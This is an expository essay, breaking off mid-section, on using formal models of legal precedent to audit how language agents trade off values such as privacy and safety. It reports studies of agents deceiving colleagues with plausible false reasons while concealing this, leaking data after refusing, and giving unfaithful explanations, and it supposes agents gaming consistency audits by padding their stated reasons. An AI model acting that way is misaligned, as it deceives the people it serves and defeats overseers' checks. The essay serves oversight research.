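# Formal models of precedent as tools for auditing how language agents weigh values

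## What an auditor of value tradeoffs needs, and why look to precedent

A precedent is a decided case that later decision-makers treat as an example or a rule. Courts in common-law countries such as England and the United States reason from precedents every day, and for about forty years researchers in AI and law have built formal models of how they do it. Such a model records which considerations favoured each side of a case, which side won, and how that result constrains later decisions. The researchers had judges and lawyers in mind, but the same kind of record could also help an auditor, meaning anyone who has to inspect and correct an AI system's decisions, examine how the system weighs one value against another.

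Language agents are language models that make decisions or take actions, often with tools such as e-mail and calendars, rather than only answering questions. Suppose a company gives its staff an agent that can read the personnel files. A team leader tells it that a colleague has missed two days of work and is not answering the phone, and asks for the colleague's home address. The colleague may be ill at home, which is a reason to release the address. But the colleague gave it only to the employer, which is a reason to withhold it. This is a value tradeoff, a decision in which considerations serving different values (here safety and privacy) point to different outcomes. Agents face small versions of it all the time. *PrivacyAlign* (Tamber, Puri and colleagues, 2026) describes every message, post or tool call an agent makes as a judgment about what is appropriate to share, with whom and under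 which conditions.

### Why written principles do not settle the case

Developers do give their models written principles, in documents called constitutions or model specifications. These typically include principles about protecting personal information and preventing harm, which conflict in the team leader's request. In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) argue that such conflicts are inevitable and are always resolved by the people or programs that mark one answer as better than another during training. They call this latitude "alignment discretion". In their example, a tired user asks for health advice. An annotator who cares most about calming the user will prefer a different answer from one who cares most about referring the user to an expert, though both work from the same principles.

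Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, tried to measure how much room the principles leave. They drew random pairs from a catalogue of 3,307 values and had language models write requests in which an assistant could not fully satisfy both. Twelve models then answered, and a grader placed each answer on a scale from strongly opposing a value to strongly favouring it. Out of more than 300,000 scenarios, over 70,000 produced substantial divergence across most of the models. Some divergence is unsurprising, since the models came from four companies. But three models also judged whether OpenAI's models had complied with OpenAI's own published specification, and any two judges agreed between 68% and 77% of the time. Their Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement that discounts chance, was only 0.42 (1 would be perfect).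 Most of the disagreements came from different readings of the text, and few from oversight. The scenarios deliberately forced conflicts, so the counts do not show how often ordinary users run into one. Newer models have since replaced most of the twelve, but the ambiguous clauses are still ambiguous when a newer model reads them.

A stricter principle can protect one value while leaving agents worse at upholding another. In *Trilemma*, Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi (2026) simulated a company in which agents acting for four employees divided up a team's tasks on Slack. Private messages revealed that two of the employees refused to work with a colleague because of past harassment, and the agent chairing the discussion kept pressing for reasons. The researchers ran seven open-weight models, with 140 agents at each level of instruction. Without any instruction about confidentiality, 71% of agents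 disclosed the refusal. A general instruction reduced this to 29%, and a strong, specific one to 1%. But with either instruction, the share of agents that deceived nobody fell from 38% to about 20%. This is a single scenario, and Taraz and colleagues do not claim that the rates carry over to others.

The auditor also cannot look up the right answer. Tamber and colleagues collected 3,516 annotations from 599 people, who marked whether agents' messages leaked sensitive information. Two people looking at the same message agreed about 78% of the time. *ToolAlignBench* (2026) makes the stronger claim that, for agents in regulated industries, no single behaviour is correct when safety training conflicts with an instruction to keep matters internal, since the company may want compliance and the regulator may want a report. The auditor can still ask whether the agent treats similar cases alike, and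 whether the company would defend the differences that the agent acts on.

### Why one good explanation is not enough

An auditor can next ask the agent for its reasons, but a single decision and its explanation don't show how the agent would decide other cases. Suppose it withholds the address, explains that home addresses are confidential, and offers to ask the personnel department for a welfare check. Few people would object to that. An agent that never gives out addresses would respond this way, but so would one that gives them out whenever a request mentions an emergency, or one that protects the address field in a database but overlooks the same address in an e-mail signature.

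*Agents of Chaos* (2026) reports a case similar to the e-mail signature example, in which an agent refused a direct request for a social security number and then forwarded the whole e-mail containing it, unredacted. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes a milder version. Agents handled passwords and other plainly sensitive data well but made mistakes where the context was more nuanced, such as leaving customer information in a public summary prepared from internal notes.

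An explanation can also fail to predict what a model does in the next case. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5.2 a traffic dilemma in which driving on would kill four men and swerving would kill four women. The model drove on, explaining that with equal numbers it followed a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved, although its stated principle implied driving on again. Across 18 models, though, the study found explanations useful on the whole. When other models predicted how a model would answer a related question, seeing its explanation removed between 11% and 37% of their errors. However, between 5% and 15% of explanations misled all the predicting models. An auditor should therefore collect explanations but check them against further cases before relying on them.

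Many models also write a reasoning trace, or chain of thought, while they work towards an answer. An auditor who can read the trace sees more than the recipient of the final message does, though how much more varies. In the Slack experiment, 41 agents made false claims to get their employee the preferred task. Twenty of them had acknowledged in the trace that the claim was false. The traces of the other 21 gave no sign of this, although each agent had read the contradicting fact earlier in the run.

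### How precedent constrains and leaves room

Courts face much the same difficulty in relating broad principles to single explained decisions, and common-law systems connect the two through the doctrine of precedent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning* gives an example from trust law. A trustee wrongfully transfers trust property to someone who knows nothing of the breach and pays nothing. The court orders the property back, giving as its reason that the recipient took trust property, in breach of trust, without paying for it. A later court with a similar case must either follow that decision or distinguish it, which means declining to follow it by pointing to a relevant difference. The court may let the second recipient keep the property if they have relied on it, say as security for a loan, but not merely because they acted in good faith.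 The first recipient also acted in good faith and lost, so such a ruling would imply that the first case was wrongly decided, and only a court with the power to overrule that case can make such a ruling.

In a book on precedent and the common law, Horty (2025) argues that people reason from precedent in everyday life, not only in law. In one of his examples, two parents agree to respect each other's decisions about the children. One evening the mother lets Emma stay up to watch television because she is nine. Emma has done her homework but not finished her dinner. The next evening Max, who is twelve, asks the father for the same thing, having finished neither his dinner nor his homework. The father can refuse because of the homework but not because of the dinner, since an unfinished dinner did not stop Emma. On Horty's account, the earlier decision establishes which reasons outweigh which,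 and later decisions must be consistent with it. His earlier paper, *Constraint and Freedom in the Common Law*, describes courts as building this ordering of reasons together, piecemeal, in response to particular circumstances. That would suit a company whose reviewers rule on an agent's decisions one at a time.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this as less ordinary. Individuals do not normally feel bound by their past decisions, and they reopen the ones they come to doubt, whereas institutions often hold to theirs even when they think them mistaken. The household example partly supports this objection. People evidently know how to reason this way, but something has to oblige them to, and the parents first had to agree to treat each other's decisions as binding.

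By default, nothing obliges a language agent to follow precedent. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) likens a model's training data to precedent, since both carry patterns from the past into new decisions. The comparison is weakest where an auditor needs it, because a lawyer can ask a judge to answer a contrary case, but nobody can ask that of a statistical pattern. A company that wants to hold its agent to precedents therefore has to set up a case base, a collection of precedents against which it checks later decisions. This is somewhat urgent because, as Buyl and colleagues note, courts develop precedents gradually, with time for review and correction, while a deployed model can repeat one discretionary choice across millions of conversations.

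The company might start with a single reviewed decision. Last month the agent refused to give a colleague's address to a worried team leader, and the reviewer upheld the refusal because the colleague had asked the company to keep the address private. This month a worried team leader asks for the address of another colleague who has made the same privacy request. The agent may still release the address if, for instance, the colleague phoned in that morning and the line went dead while they were calling for help. The team leader's worry alone does not justify releasing it, because the team leader in the earlier case was also worried.

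### Readable, faithful, open to challenge

An auditor has to ask whether people can read an account of a decision, whether it is faithful, and whether anyone can use it to challenge the decision. An account from either the agent or a case base can meet some of these requirements and not others.

Readability is the easiest to judge, since the auditor can show the explanation to someone. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches what produced the decision. The auditor has nothing to compare the explanation with, because the true causes of a model's behaviour are usually unknown, as Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Would this change your answer?* They instead judge an explanation by whether it helps an observer predict what the model will do when the input changes, an approach that *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) set out earlier. If an explanation passes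 this test, the auditor has some reason to trust it about how the agent behaves, though it may still be wrong about the computation inside the model.

Contestability is a person's ability to challenge a decision at an identifiable point and have it corrected. In Europe, Article 22 of the GDPR already gives people a right to contest certain automated decisions. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, argue that contestability centers on giving the person enough information to have a basis for demanding that the decision be revoked. They distinguish this from recourse, which is advice on how to get a better decision next time. Explanations often don't provide that basis. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, show that common explanation methods can reveal an error near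 a person's case without showing that the person's own decision was wrong. Better grounds for reversal include a false entry about the person or an overlooked fact that would have changed the outcome. A precedent that the decision contradicts seems to be another such ground. Leofante, Ayoobi and colleagues (2024), in *Contestable AI needs Computational Argumentation*, also require a contestable system to revise how it decides after a successful challenge.

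People can sometimes challenge a decision without a faithful explanation of how the model reached it. The colleague whose address was disclosed can show that the disclosure contradicts last month's ruling. But the company learns little from reversing that one decision about how to prevent the next disclosure.

An auditor can be misled by false legibility, where an explanation seems full and clear but does not match what drives the agent's decisions. In the Slack experiment, 107 of the 135 agents that tried to keep their employee away from Bob gave false or misleading reasons, and Taraz and colleagues describe the agents' explanations as plausible and professional in tone. Well-meant prompting can have a similar effect. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, asked ten models to edit a text just enough to change their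 own verdict on it. When the models first had to name the key evidence for the verdict, their edits fell more often on the words that human readers had marked as important but changed the verdict less often, so the explanations looked more human but were less accurate. Larger models did better on both measures, so the two can improve together. Using a case base does not rule out false legibility. An auditor could draw up a tidy ordering of reasons that fits every past decision, even though the agent had been reacting to how urgently people phrased their requests.

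An audit built on precedent therefore has to do more than record decisions. The auditor first describes the considerations on either side of each decision, the outcome, and the reason given for it, then checks whether the decision contradicts an earlier one. The people affected, or a reviewer acting for them, can then challenge the description, the reason or the precedent itself, and the company corrects whatever they show to be wrong. Next, the auditor tests the record against behaviour by changing a fact in the request and running the agent again to see whether it decides as the recorded priorities predict. Finally, the auditor gives the account to some human overseers and not to others, and compares how many bad decisions each group catches.

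## Describing decisions as factors for and against

Before an auditor can compare an agent's decisions, someone has to describe them in common terms. The facts alone don't provide those terms, since one request is about a home address, another about a salary, and a third about the reason for someone's sick leave. Courts have the same difficulty. *HYPO'S Legacy*, Bench-Capon's 2017 survey of research on legal precedent, describes a line of cases in which judges treated a scaffold, an elevator, a coffee urn and a bottle of aerated water as similar to a car because all of them were dangerous without looking dangerous. To compare cases as a court does, a program therefore needs a list of legally relevant features.

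### HYPO's dimensions

Kevin Ashley and Edwina Rissland drew up such a list in the 1980s for HYPO, a program that constructed arguments about American trade secret law. In a trade secret dispute, a company (the plaintiff) accuses a competitor (the defendant) of taking confidential information about a product. The plaintiff has to show that the information was valuable, that the plaintiff made reasonable efforts to keep it secret, and that the defendant obtained or used it wrongfully. The defendant usually replies that the information was available from legitimate sources, or that the defendant developed it independently.

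HYPO describes these disputes along thirteen "dimensions". *Compare and Contrast* (Ashley and Rissland, 1987) uses the disclosure of secrets as an example. This dimension applies only if the plaintiff disclosed the information to outsiders, a condition called a prerequisite. Its "focal slot" is the fact that makes a case stronger or weaker, here the number of outsiders. Its range gives the direction of the effect, which is that each additional outsider weakens the plaintiff's position. If a case meets only some of a dimension's prerequisites, HYPO records a near miss.

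The program then looks for the stored cases closest to the new one. One precedent is closer than another only if it shares with the new case every dimension that the other does, plus at least one more. HYPO therefore doesn't need to assume that three similarities outweigh two different ones, but it often cannot rank two precedents.

### Cite, distinguish, rebut

HYPO uses these comparisons to write an argument in three steps. Ashley and Rissland demonstrate this with a dispute between Crown Industries, which had developed a hydraulic power pack for automatic doors, and Kawneer, which later brought out a competing product. Crown had sold its power packs to several shops and disclosed details to outsiders.

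1. Kawneer cites a precedent, *Midland-Ross*, in which the plaintiff had also disclosed its secrets to outsiders and lost.
2. Crown distinguishes that case, because the plaintiff there had told 100 outsiders and Crown told only a handful. It adds a counterexample, *Data General*, in which the plaintiff won despite disclosures to 6,000 outsiders.
3. Kawneer rebuts the counterexample. The outsiders in *Data General* had agreed to keep the information confidential, and Crown's had not.

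Confidential disclosure was a near miss in Crown's case, and HYPO uses near misses to suggest hypothetical cases. If Crown's outsiders had promised confidentiality, *Data General* would become the closest precedent and Crown's position would be much stronger. HYPO had picked *Midland-Ross* for Kawneer, and the real court also relied on it in rejecting Crown's claim.

HYPO leaves the decision to its user, which limits an auditor less than it would a judge. An auditor reviewing an agent's decision could use the best precedent on each side, the difference each side would point to, and the missing fact that would have changed the argument.

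### CATO's factors

In the 1990s Vincent Aleven, working with Ashley, built a successor called CATO to teach law students how to distinguish cases. CATO replaced the dimensions with 26 factors, which an analyst marked as present or absent in each of 148 cases. Each factor always favours the same side. "Secrets disclosed to outsiders", for instance, favours the defendant, and CATO does not record how many outsiders there were.

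Describing cases as factors for and against makes it easy to work out which differences between two cases a party can use. Suppose a plaintiff relies on a precedent that an earlier plaintiff won. The defendant can point to a pro-plaintiff factor that was present then and is missing now, or to a pro-defendant factor that is new. All other differences make the plaintiff's case stronger than the precedent, so mentioning them would hurt the defendant.

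Some usable differences are still unimportant, and CATO handles these with a hierarchy of factors. Individual factors are reasons for or against more abstract ones, which lead up to five legal issues. Suppose the defendant in the precedent bribed an employee, while the new defendant used deception. The plaintiff can downplay this difference because both acts are improper means of getting the information. If nothing in the new case supports the same abstract factor as the bribe, the defendant can emphasise the difference instead.

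Using factors has a drawback, however. As Bench-Capon points out, the analyst decides where on a dimension a fact starts to favour one side, and the parties no longer argue about it. Crown's best reply to *Midland-Ross* was that disclosure to a handful of outsiders differs from disclosure to 100. In CATO, if the analyst decides that a handful is enough, both cases contain the disclosure factor and Crown can no longer make that reply.

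The absence of a factor can also be hard to interpret. Bench-Capon and Atkinson (2021), in *Precedential Constraint*, list three reasons why the disclosure factor might be missing from a case. The plaintiff may have told nobody, told too few people to matter, or disclosed the secret in a public forum, for which CATO has a separate and stronger factor. None of these counts as a point for the plaintiff. CATO's designers created factors for both sides of a dimension only where judges had recognised both. They included a factor for taking no security measures because judges had explicitly called this a strength for the defendant, but they found no judge who had credited a plaintiff merely for not disclosing the secret.

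### From factors to values

Factors show what a court weighed but not why it mattered. In 2003 Trevor Bench-Capon and Giovanni Sartor proposed attaching to each factor the value that a decision for the favoured side would promote. For example, a plaintiff's security measures are a reason to decide for the plaintiff, and doing so encourages people to look after their own secrets. Suppose the defendant replies that anyone could have worked out the information by taking the product apart. Deciding for the defendant on that basis would promote the value of letting people use what they can lawfully find out. If the plaintiff wins, the court has preferred the first factor to the second, which on Bench-Capon and Sartor's account reveals that it also prefers the first value to the second.

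The second preference applies more widely than the first because it covers new cases with different factors that serve the same values. This is useful to an auditor who wants to know how an agent ranks privacy against helpfulness in general, but it is also risky. Bench-Capon and Atkinson leave values out of their model, partly because it is unclear how strongly different factors promote a value and whether a preference found on one legal issue holds on another. An agent might put the privacy of medical records above a colleague's convenience and still give out desk numbers without being inconsistent. A ranking of values taken from a few decisions is therefore best treated as a guess about later ones.

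### Learning the weights from cases

In *Predicting trade secret case outcomes using argument schemes*, Grabmair (2017) tried to estimate from decided cases how much each factor matters to each value. Grabmair's program, VJAP, uses four values: the plaintiff's interests in its property and in confidentiality, and the public's interests in fair competition and in using public information. The dissertation behind that paper, *Modeling Purposive Legal Argumentation and Case Outcome Prediction Using Argument Schemes* (Grabmair, 2016), explains that a factor can affect a value in several ways. For example, a unique product makes the property interest more legitimate, while disclosing the information in negotiations waives that interest.

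Each effect has a weight, normally between 0 and 1, and there are 55 weights in all. For each case, VJAP builds a graph of arguments for both sides, including comparisons with precedents, and uses the weights to calculate a confidence that the plaintiff should win. It predicts a win for the plaintiff if this confidence is above 0.5. To learn the weights, VJAP starts with random ones, changes one at a time, and keeps the change if its predictions on the training cases are at least as accurate as before. It occasionally keeps a change that makes the predictions less accurate, so that the search does not get stuck.

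Grabmair tested VJAP on 121 cases that had at least one factor on each side, predicting each case after training on the other 120. The best version, which could cite only cases from earlier years, was right 84.3% of the time. Always guessing that the plaintiff wins would have been right 61.2% of the time. Naive Bayes, a standard statistical classifier that produces no legal arguments, also scored 84.3% and did slightly better than VJAP when both had fewer training cases (85.1% against 82.1%). Producing arguments therefore seems to have reduced accuracy only slightly, if at all, although Grabmair did no significance tests because the cases were few and hand-picked.

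The weights are less reassuring. Grabmair saved them from all 121 training runs, whose training data differed by only one case. In VJAP's best version, the values of the weight for how far a noncompetition agreement protects the plaintiff's confidentiality were spread fairly evenly across the whole scale. In a simpler version, which only added up the weights on each side and was right 80.2% of the time, the same weight was usually low. Other weights were more stable, such as the one for a plaintiff having taken no security measures, which was usually high in both versions.

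Some of the spread may come from the search, which took only 300 steps. But the spread also suggests that very different weights can predict the outcomes about equally well. If an auditor trained a model like this once on an agent's decisions, and some effect on privacy got a weight of 0.7, that number could be an accident of the run. The auditor would need to repeat the training and rely only on weights that recur across runs.

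### A catalogue for the office agent

For the agent that handles requests for personnel information, a company could start with six factors:

| Label | Factor | Favours | Main value |
|---|---|---|---|
| r1 | Someone's safety is at stake | Release | Safety |
| r2 | The requester's job needs the information | Release | Helpfulness |
| r3 | People in the company already know it | Release | Helpfulness |
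| w1 | The information is sensitive | Withholding | Privacy |
| w2 | Its subject asked for privacy | Withholding | Privacy |
| w3 | The requester is unverified | Withholding | Security |

Last month's refusal to give a worried team leader a colleague's address is recorded as a fact situation (r1, w1 and w2), an outcome (withholding) and a stated reason (w2).

The column of values is a simplification. If half the office already knows an address, there is less privacy left to protect, but releasing the address is not especially helpful. VJAP can represent this as an effect that makes an interest less legitimate, but a scheme with one value per factor cannot. The company should also be careful with absent factors, because a colleague who never asked for privacy has not agreed to disclosure. If reviewers want consent to count in favour of release, they need to add it as a separate factor.

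#### Yes-or-no factors or degrees

This month's request, where the line went dead during the colleague's call for help, is also recorded as r1, w1 and w2. The call is a strong ground for distinguishing last month's refusal, but the catalogue has no factor for it.

The company could record degrees instead. Bench-Capon illustrates this with American cases on when police may search a car without a warrant, which he plots on two axes, urgency and privacy. At the extremes one consideration decides the case, and in between courts weigh them against each other. Requests for addresses could be plotted in a similar way. But someone would have to place every request on both scales, and the company would need many decided cases to locate the dividing line.

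A simpler solution is to add a second, stronger factor for direct evidence of an emergency, much as CATO has a separate factor for disclosure in a public forum. The company could also adopt Bench-Capon and Atkinson's proposal to keep yes-or-no factors but treat rulings on when a factor applies as precedents. If a reviewer rules that two days' absence without contact is enough for r1, three days' absence in similar circumstances is enough too. This second option seems better for an audit, because a person can then challenge the threshold as well as the final decision.

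#### A flat list or a hierarchy

A flat list of six factors is manageable, but it makes precedents easy to avoid. Suppose one ruling establishes that r1 outweighs w1, and another that r2 outweighs w3. A request with all four factors seems like a clear case for release, but if the company compares whole cases, w3 distinguishes the first ruling and w1 distinguishes the second, so neither applies. Grouping the factors by issue avoids this problem. One issue could be whether the requester is entitled to ask (r2 and w3), and another whether the disclosure itself is justified (the rest). Bench-Capon and Atkinson cite an experiment on trade secret cases in which a program that reasoned issue by issue reached a prediction in 99.5% of cases, compared with 73.1% for one that compared whole cases.

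These figures show how often the programs could answer, not how often they were right, and keeping issues strictly separate can make a model less accurate. When Grabmair restricted VJAP to weighing factors within each issue, its accuracy fell from 79.3% to 69.4%. The full version could argue, for instance, that a plaintiff with very valuable information should face a lower standard for showing that it had kept the information secret. Factors in office requests probably interact in similar ways, since few people would insist on the usual identity checks while someone is calling for help. A company that groups its factors should therefore let reviewers argue that factors in one group affect how another group is judged.

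#### Written by experts or proposed by a model

Experts wrote the trade secret catalogues from judges' opinions, so a lawyer can check the source of every factor. The work is slow and continues after the first version. CATO's larger collection of cases added twelve factors with no counterpart in HYPO. Experts also disagree about which issues a factor belongs to. Grabmair rebuilt an earlier prediction program and ran it on 185 cases. Its accuracy was 85.4% with its original assignment of factors to issues, and 79% with VJAP's assignment, which differed in a few places.

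A language model could read thousands of past requests and propose recurring considerations much faster, including some that the company's experts had not thought of. Finding known factors in a new request is a separate task. But the model's list might mainly reflect what people mention when they explain themselves. If the same model runs the agent, it may also leave out the considerations that the agent overlooks. It would be sensible to have the model propose factors and have reviewers accept each one only after finding real decisions in which it should have made a difference.

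#### When a factor is missing

Suppose a team leader asks for the address of a colleague who has stopped coming to work, and the agent releases it. The record contains r1 and w1. A month later, a different manager makes the same request about another employee. She never asked for privacy in general, but she did complain to the personnel department that this manager had followed her home. The record again contains r1 and w1.

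An agent that releases both addresses looks consistent, although the second release could put the employee in danger. If it refuses the second request, it appears to contradict its own precedent. The catalogue needs another factor in favour of withholding, which applies when the subject wants protection from the requester. Checking the existing records against each other would not reveal that this factor is missing.

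Something like this may have happened in the trade secret collection. Grabmair's list of cases gives *Dravo*, *Revcor* and *Speciner* the same three factors: the plaintiff had disclosed information in negotiations, the defendant could have worked it out from the product, and the two companies' products were identical. The plaintiffs won *Dravo* and *Revcor*, but the defendant won *Speciner*. The courts may have disagreed, or *Speciner* may have depended on a fact that no factor captures. Only reading the original opinions could show which. The company should likewise keep the original request and the agent's messages with each list of factors, so that a reviewer can check them when two matching records have different outcomes or when someone complains about a decision that looks consistent.

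## Checking whether a decision contradicts earlier ones

Once each decision is recorded as factors, an outcome and a stated reason, a program can look for contradictions. The definition of a contradiction depends on which parts of a precedent bind later courts, and legal theorists disagree about this. Some think only the facts and the outcome do, which leads to the result model. Others, including Horty, think the court's stated reason does too, which leads to the reason model. An auditor who chooses between the models is deciding how far an agent's explanation should commit it in later cases.

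Suppose the company starts its case base with two reviewed decisions about home addresses. In the first, an employee stops answering messages after reporting chest pains, and the company's safety officer, whose job includes checking on staff, asks for his address. The employee had once asked the company to keep it private, but the agent releases it because someone's safety is at stake. In the second, someone raises the same worry from an account that nobody can verify, so the agent withholds the address.

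| | For release | For withholding | Outcome | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precedent 1 | r1 (safety), r2 (job needs it) | w1 (sensitive), w2 (asked for privacy) | Release | r1 |
| Precedent 2 | r1 (safety) | w1 (sensitive), w2 (asked for privacy), w3 (unverified) | Withhold | w3 |

The catalogue's sixth factor, r3 (people in the company already know it), is absent from both cases.

### The result model and the reason model

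In the result model, a precedent forces the same outcome in any new case that is at least as strong for the winning side. *Distinguishing and Reinterpreting in the Reason Model of Precedent* (Mullins, 2026) defines such a case as one that contains every factor that favoured the winner in the precedent and no factor against the winner that the precedent lacked. Lawyers call this a fortiori reasoning. If the company released an address despite a request for privacy, it should also release one in an otherwise identical case where nobody asked for privacy.

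Now a team leader asks for the address of a colleague who has gone silent and never asked for privacy. The record contains r1 and w1. The case for withholding is weaker than in precedent 1, because w2 is missing. But the team leader's job does not require the address, so r2 is missing and the case for release is weaker too. The result model therefore leaves the agent free to decide either way.

The reason model gives a different answer because it uses the stated reason. In precedent 1, the agent named r1 alone as sufficient for release, although the officer's job also favoured it. The precedent therefore ranks r1 above w1 and w2 together. An agent that now withholds the address because of w1 would be ranking w1 above r1, which contradicts the precedent, so the case base forces release.

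The definitions behind this are short:

- **Priority ordering.** A decision ranks its stated reason above every set of losing-side factors that was present. It also ranks any larger set containing the stated reason above them. The ordering for the whole case base collects the rankings from all its precedents.
- **Consistency.** A case base is inconsistent if its ordering ranks one set of factors above another and also ranks the second above the first.
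- **Permitted and forced decisions.** Against a consistent case base, the agent may decide a case for a given reason if adding that decision keeps the case base consistent. An outcome is forced if no reason for the opposite outcome would do so.

An auditor can apply these definitions by comparing the new case with one precedent at a time, without writing out the whole ordering. *A Formal Analysis of some Factor- and Precedent-based Accounts of Precedential Constraint* (Prakken, 2021) proves that in a consistent case base, an outcome is forced exactly when a single precedent with that outcome has no relevant difference from the new case. For each such precedent, the auditor checks that the new case contains the whole stated reason and no factor for the losing side that the precedent lacked. For the result model, the auditor replaces the stated reason with all the precedent's factors for the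 winning side.

With three factors on each side, the company can count how many situations each precedent settles. Each side has seven non-empty sets of factors, so there are 49 situations with at least one factor on each side. Under the reason model, Precedent 1 forces release when r1 is present and w3 is absent. Four release sets contain r1, and three non-empty withholding sets leave out w3, so the precedent settles 4 × 3 = 12 situations. Under the result model, r2 must also be present. Only two release sets contain both r1 and r2, so the precedent settles 2 × 3 = 6.

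Precedent 2 also contained r1, but it did not contradict precedent 1. The unverified account (w3) was a new factor, and precedent 1 does not rank r1 above it. The agent could distinguish the earlier case, but only by including w3 in its reason. If it had withheld the address because of w1, the check would have found a contradiction even though the outcome was the same. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (2025) describes a stricter model in which a precedent binds whenever its stated reason applies, so the agent could not distinguish the earlier case this way. Under that model, precedent 1 would require release in all 28 situations containing r1, including the one with the unverified account.

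Distinguishing a precedent also creates new constraints. Precedent 2 ranks w3 above r1, so it forces withholding whenever the requester is unverified and safety is the only consideration on the other side. That settles four more situations, bringing the total for the two precedents to 16 of the 49. In the result model they settle only seven.

The gaps are much larger with a realistic catalogue of factors. Bench-Capon and Atkinson point out that CATO's 13 factors for each side in trade secret law allow 67,108,864 comparisons between a set of plaintiff factors and a set of defendant factors. One precedent can settle many of these comparisons, but Bench-Capon and Atkinson still conclude that the result model would rarely give a court any guidance. In an office, by contrast, the same few kinds of request recur, so a small case base might cover most requests even though it leaves most possible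 situations unsettled.

For an open case, the check can still show a reviewer what each precedent leaves unresolved. Suppose a request contains r1, r2, w1 and w3. Precedent 1 would support release except that it lacked w3, and precedent 2 would support withholding except that it lacked r2. The reviewer has to decide whether the requester's need for the information makes up for the missing verification. Prakken also proved that when two precedents with opposite outcomes both differ from a new case, neither list of differences can contain the other, so an auditor who wants to call one precedent closer has to judge how important the differences are.

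### What the check reports

Last month's refusal, which the reviewer upheld, contained r1, w1 and w2, and the stated reason was w2. If precedent 1 is already in the case base, this refusal contradicts it. Precedent 1's stated reason is present in the new case, and both factors against release were present in precedent 1. The check could report the conflict like this:

> Precedent 1 required release. This decision ranks w2 above r1, but precedent 1 ranks r1 above w2. Every factor for withholding in this case was also present in precedent 1.

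The company can now debate whether the agent or the reviewer recorded a factor wrongly, or whether the refusal or precedent 1 was a mistake. The check doesn't show which of these happened. Its result also depends on the choice of model. Under the result model, the company could keep both decisions without contradiction, because precedent 1 had r2 and last month's case did not.

*Bridging Case-based Reasoning in Law and Reasoning about Classifiers* (Liu, Lorini and colleagues, 2022) translates precedents into statements about a classifier, a function that assigns an outcome to each set of factors. This helps explain why the models disagree. In the result model, a precedent fixes only the classifier's outcome for the actual facts. In the reason model, it fixes the outcome for a reduced case, which contains the stated reason and all the losing-side factors but none of the other winning-side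 factors. For precedent 1, the reduced case contains r1, w1 and w2, and the classifier must assign it the outcome "release the address".

These are exactly the factors in last month's refusal. By naming r1 alone, the agent implied that it would have released the address even if the officer's job had not required it. A real case then came up in which nobody's job required the address, and the agent withheld it. Instead of waiting for such a case, an auditor could construct one and give it to the agent, though a single answer would not establish how the agent usually behaves.

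### Auditing the choice of stated reason

Suppose the agent had explained precedent 1 by saying that the officer needed the address for the job and that someone's safety was at stake. This would commit the agent to less than citing safety alone, even though it sounds more thorough. If the stated reason is r1 and r2 together, precedent 1 forces release only when both are present, so it settles six situations instead of 12. Each further factor halves the number again. Mullins similarly points out that a court ruling that relies on more facts applies to fewer later cases.

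An agent that lists two reasons can also be ambiguous, because it may mean that they were sufficient together or that either was sufficient alone. Bench-Capon and Atkinson discuss an American case in which the judge awarded legal fees on three separate grounds, each of them sufficient, and they recommend recording a separate rule for each ground. If the agent meant that either r1 or r2 was sufficient alone, precedent 1 settles 18 situations. The same facts and outcome can therefore bind the agent in 6, 12 or 18 situations, depending on how someone interprets its explanation.

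This makes it easy to weaken an audit through the stated reason. An agent that always names every favourable factor will contradict its precedents less often than one that names only the decisive factor, even if it acts no more consistently. If a company rewards agents for passing the check, training could well teach them to give long reasons. The auditor should record how many of the available factors the agent names, and ask which of the named factors it could have done without. Naming very few factors creates the opposite problem, because a short reason may commit the company to releasing information in cases that nobody had considered.

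Courts face a similar temptation when they interpret earlier decisions. Mullins describes "restrictive reinterpretation", in which a later court treats a fact as necessary to an earlier decision even though the earlier court did not rely on it. For example, the doctrine of common employment made employees rather than their employers liable for injuries to fellow employees. Before the doctrine was abolished, the House of Lords avoided it by reinterpreting earlier cases as limited to employees engaged in the same enterprise.

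The company could use this method to resolve its own contradiction. If it now reads precedent 1 as having depended on r1 and r2 together, last month's refusal is consistent with that precedent. But the silent colleague's case, with only r1 and w1, could then again be decided either way. Mullins proves that such a reinterpretation can never make a consistent case base inconsistent, and that it preserves everything the result model would require. But if a court may reinterpret every precedent this way, it can eventually replace each stated reason with the full list of factors favoring the winning side. The reason model then becomes identical to the result model, and the stated reasons no longer constrain later decisions.

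In response, Mullins treats the practice as a limited form of overruling, which needs its own justification because it removes part of the earlier court's ruling. Distinguishing needs no such justification, because the new case contains something the earlier court never considered. In an audit, if a team defends its agent by pointing to a new factor, the company can check whether that factor is present. If the team instead defends it by rewriting an old reason, the company is changing its precedent and should do so openly, keeping the original wording on file.

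Counting the absence of a factor as a factor can have the same effect, even if nobody rewrites a reason. Suppose the company decides that "the requester's job does not need the information" counts as a factor for withholding. The silent colleague's case now contains a factor for withholding that precedent 1 lacked, so the agent can distinguish the precedent. Precedent 1 again settles only six of the original situations. Prakken shows that this problem arises only in the reason model. In the result model, a missing winning-side factor is already a relevant difference, so adding its negation changes nothing. The company should decide early which absences count as factors, because a later change could weaken many precedents at once.

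### When the case base already contains a contradiction

Reviewers will sometimes disagree, and the company may find that it has upheld both precedent 1 and last month's refusal, which makes its case base inconsistent. The basic definitions permit a decision only if the case base is consistent after the decision is added, which is impossible if it was already inconsistent. One disagreement about home addresses would therefore leave the agent with no permitted decision about anything, even a desk number.

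*Precedential Constraint Derived from Inconsistent Case Bases* (Canavotto, 2022) develops Horty's suggested repair, which permits any decision that adds no new inconsistency. The rule prohibits a decision that has at least one "defeater" and no "supporter" among the precedents. A defeater is a precedent that contained the reason now offered but was decided the other way, for a reason also present in the new case. A supporter is a precedent that was decided the same way, for a reason that is part of the one now offered, and that contained every opposing factor in the new case.

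With last month's refusal added to the two precedents, three requests come out as follows:

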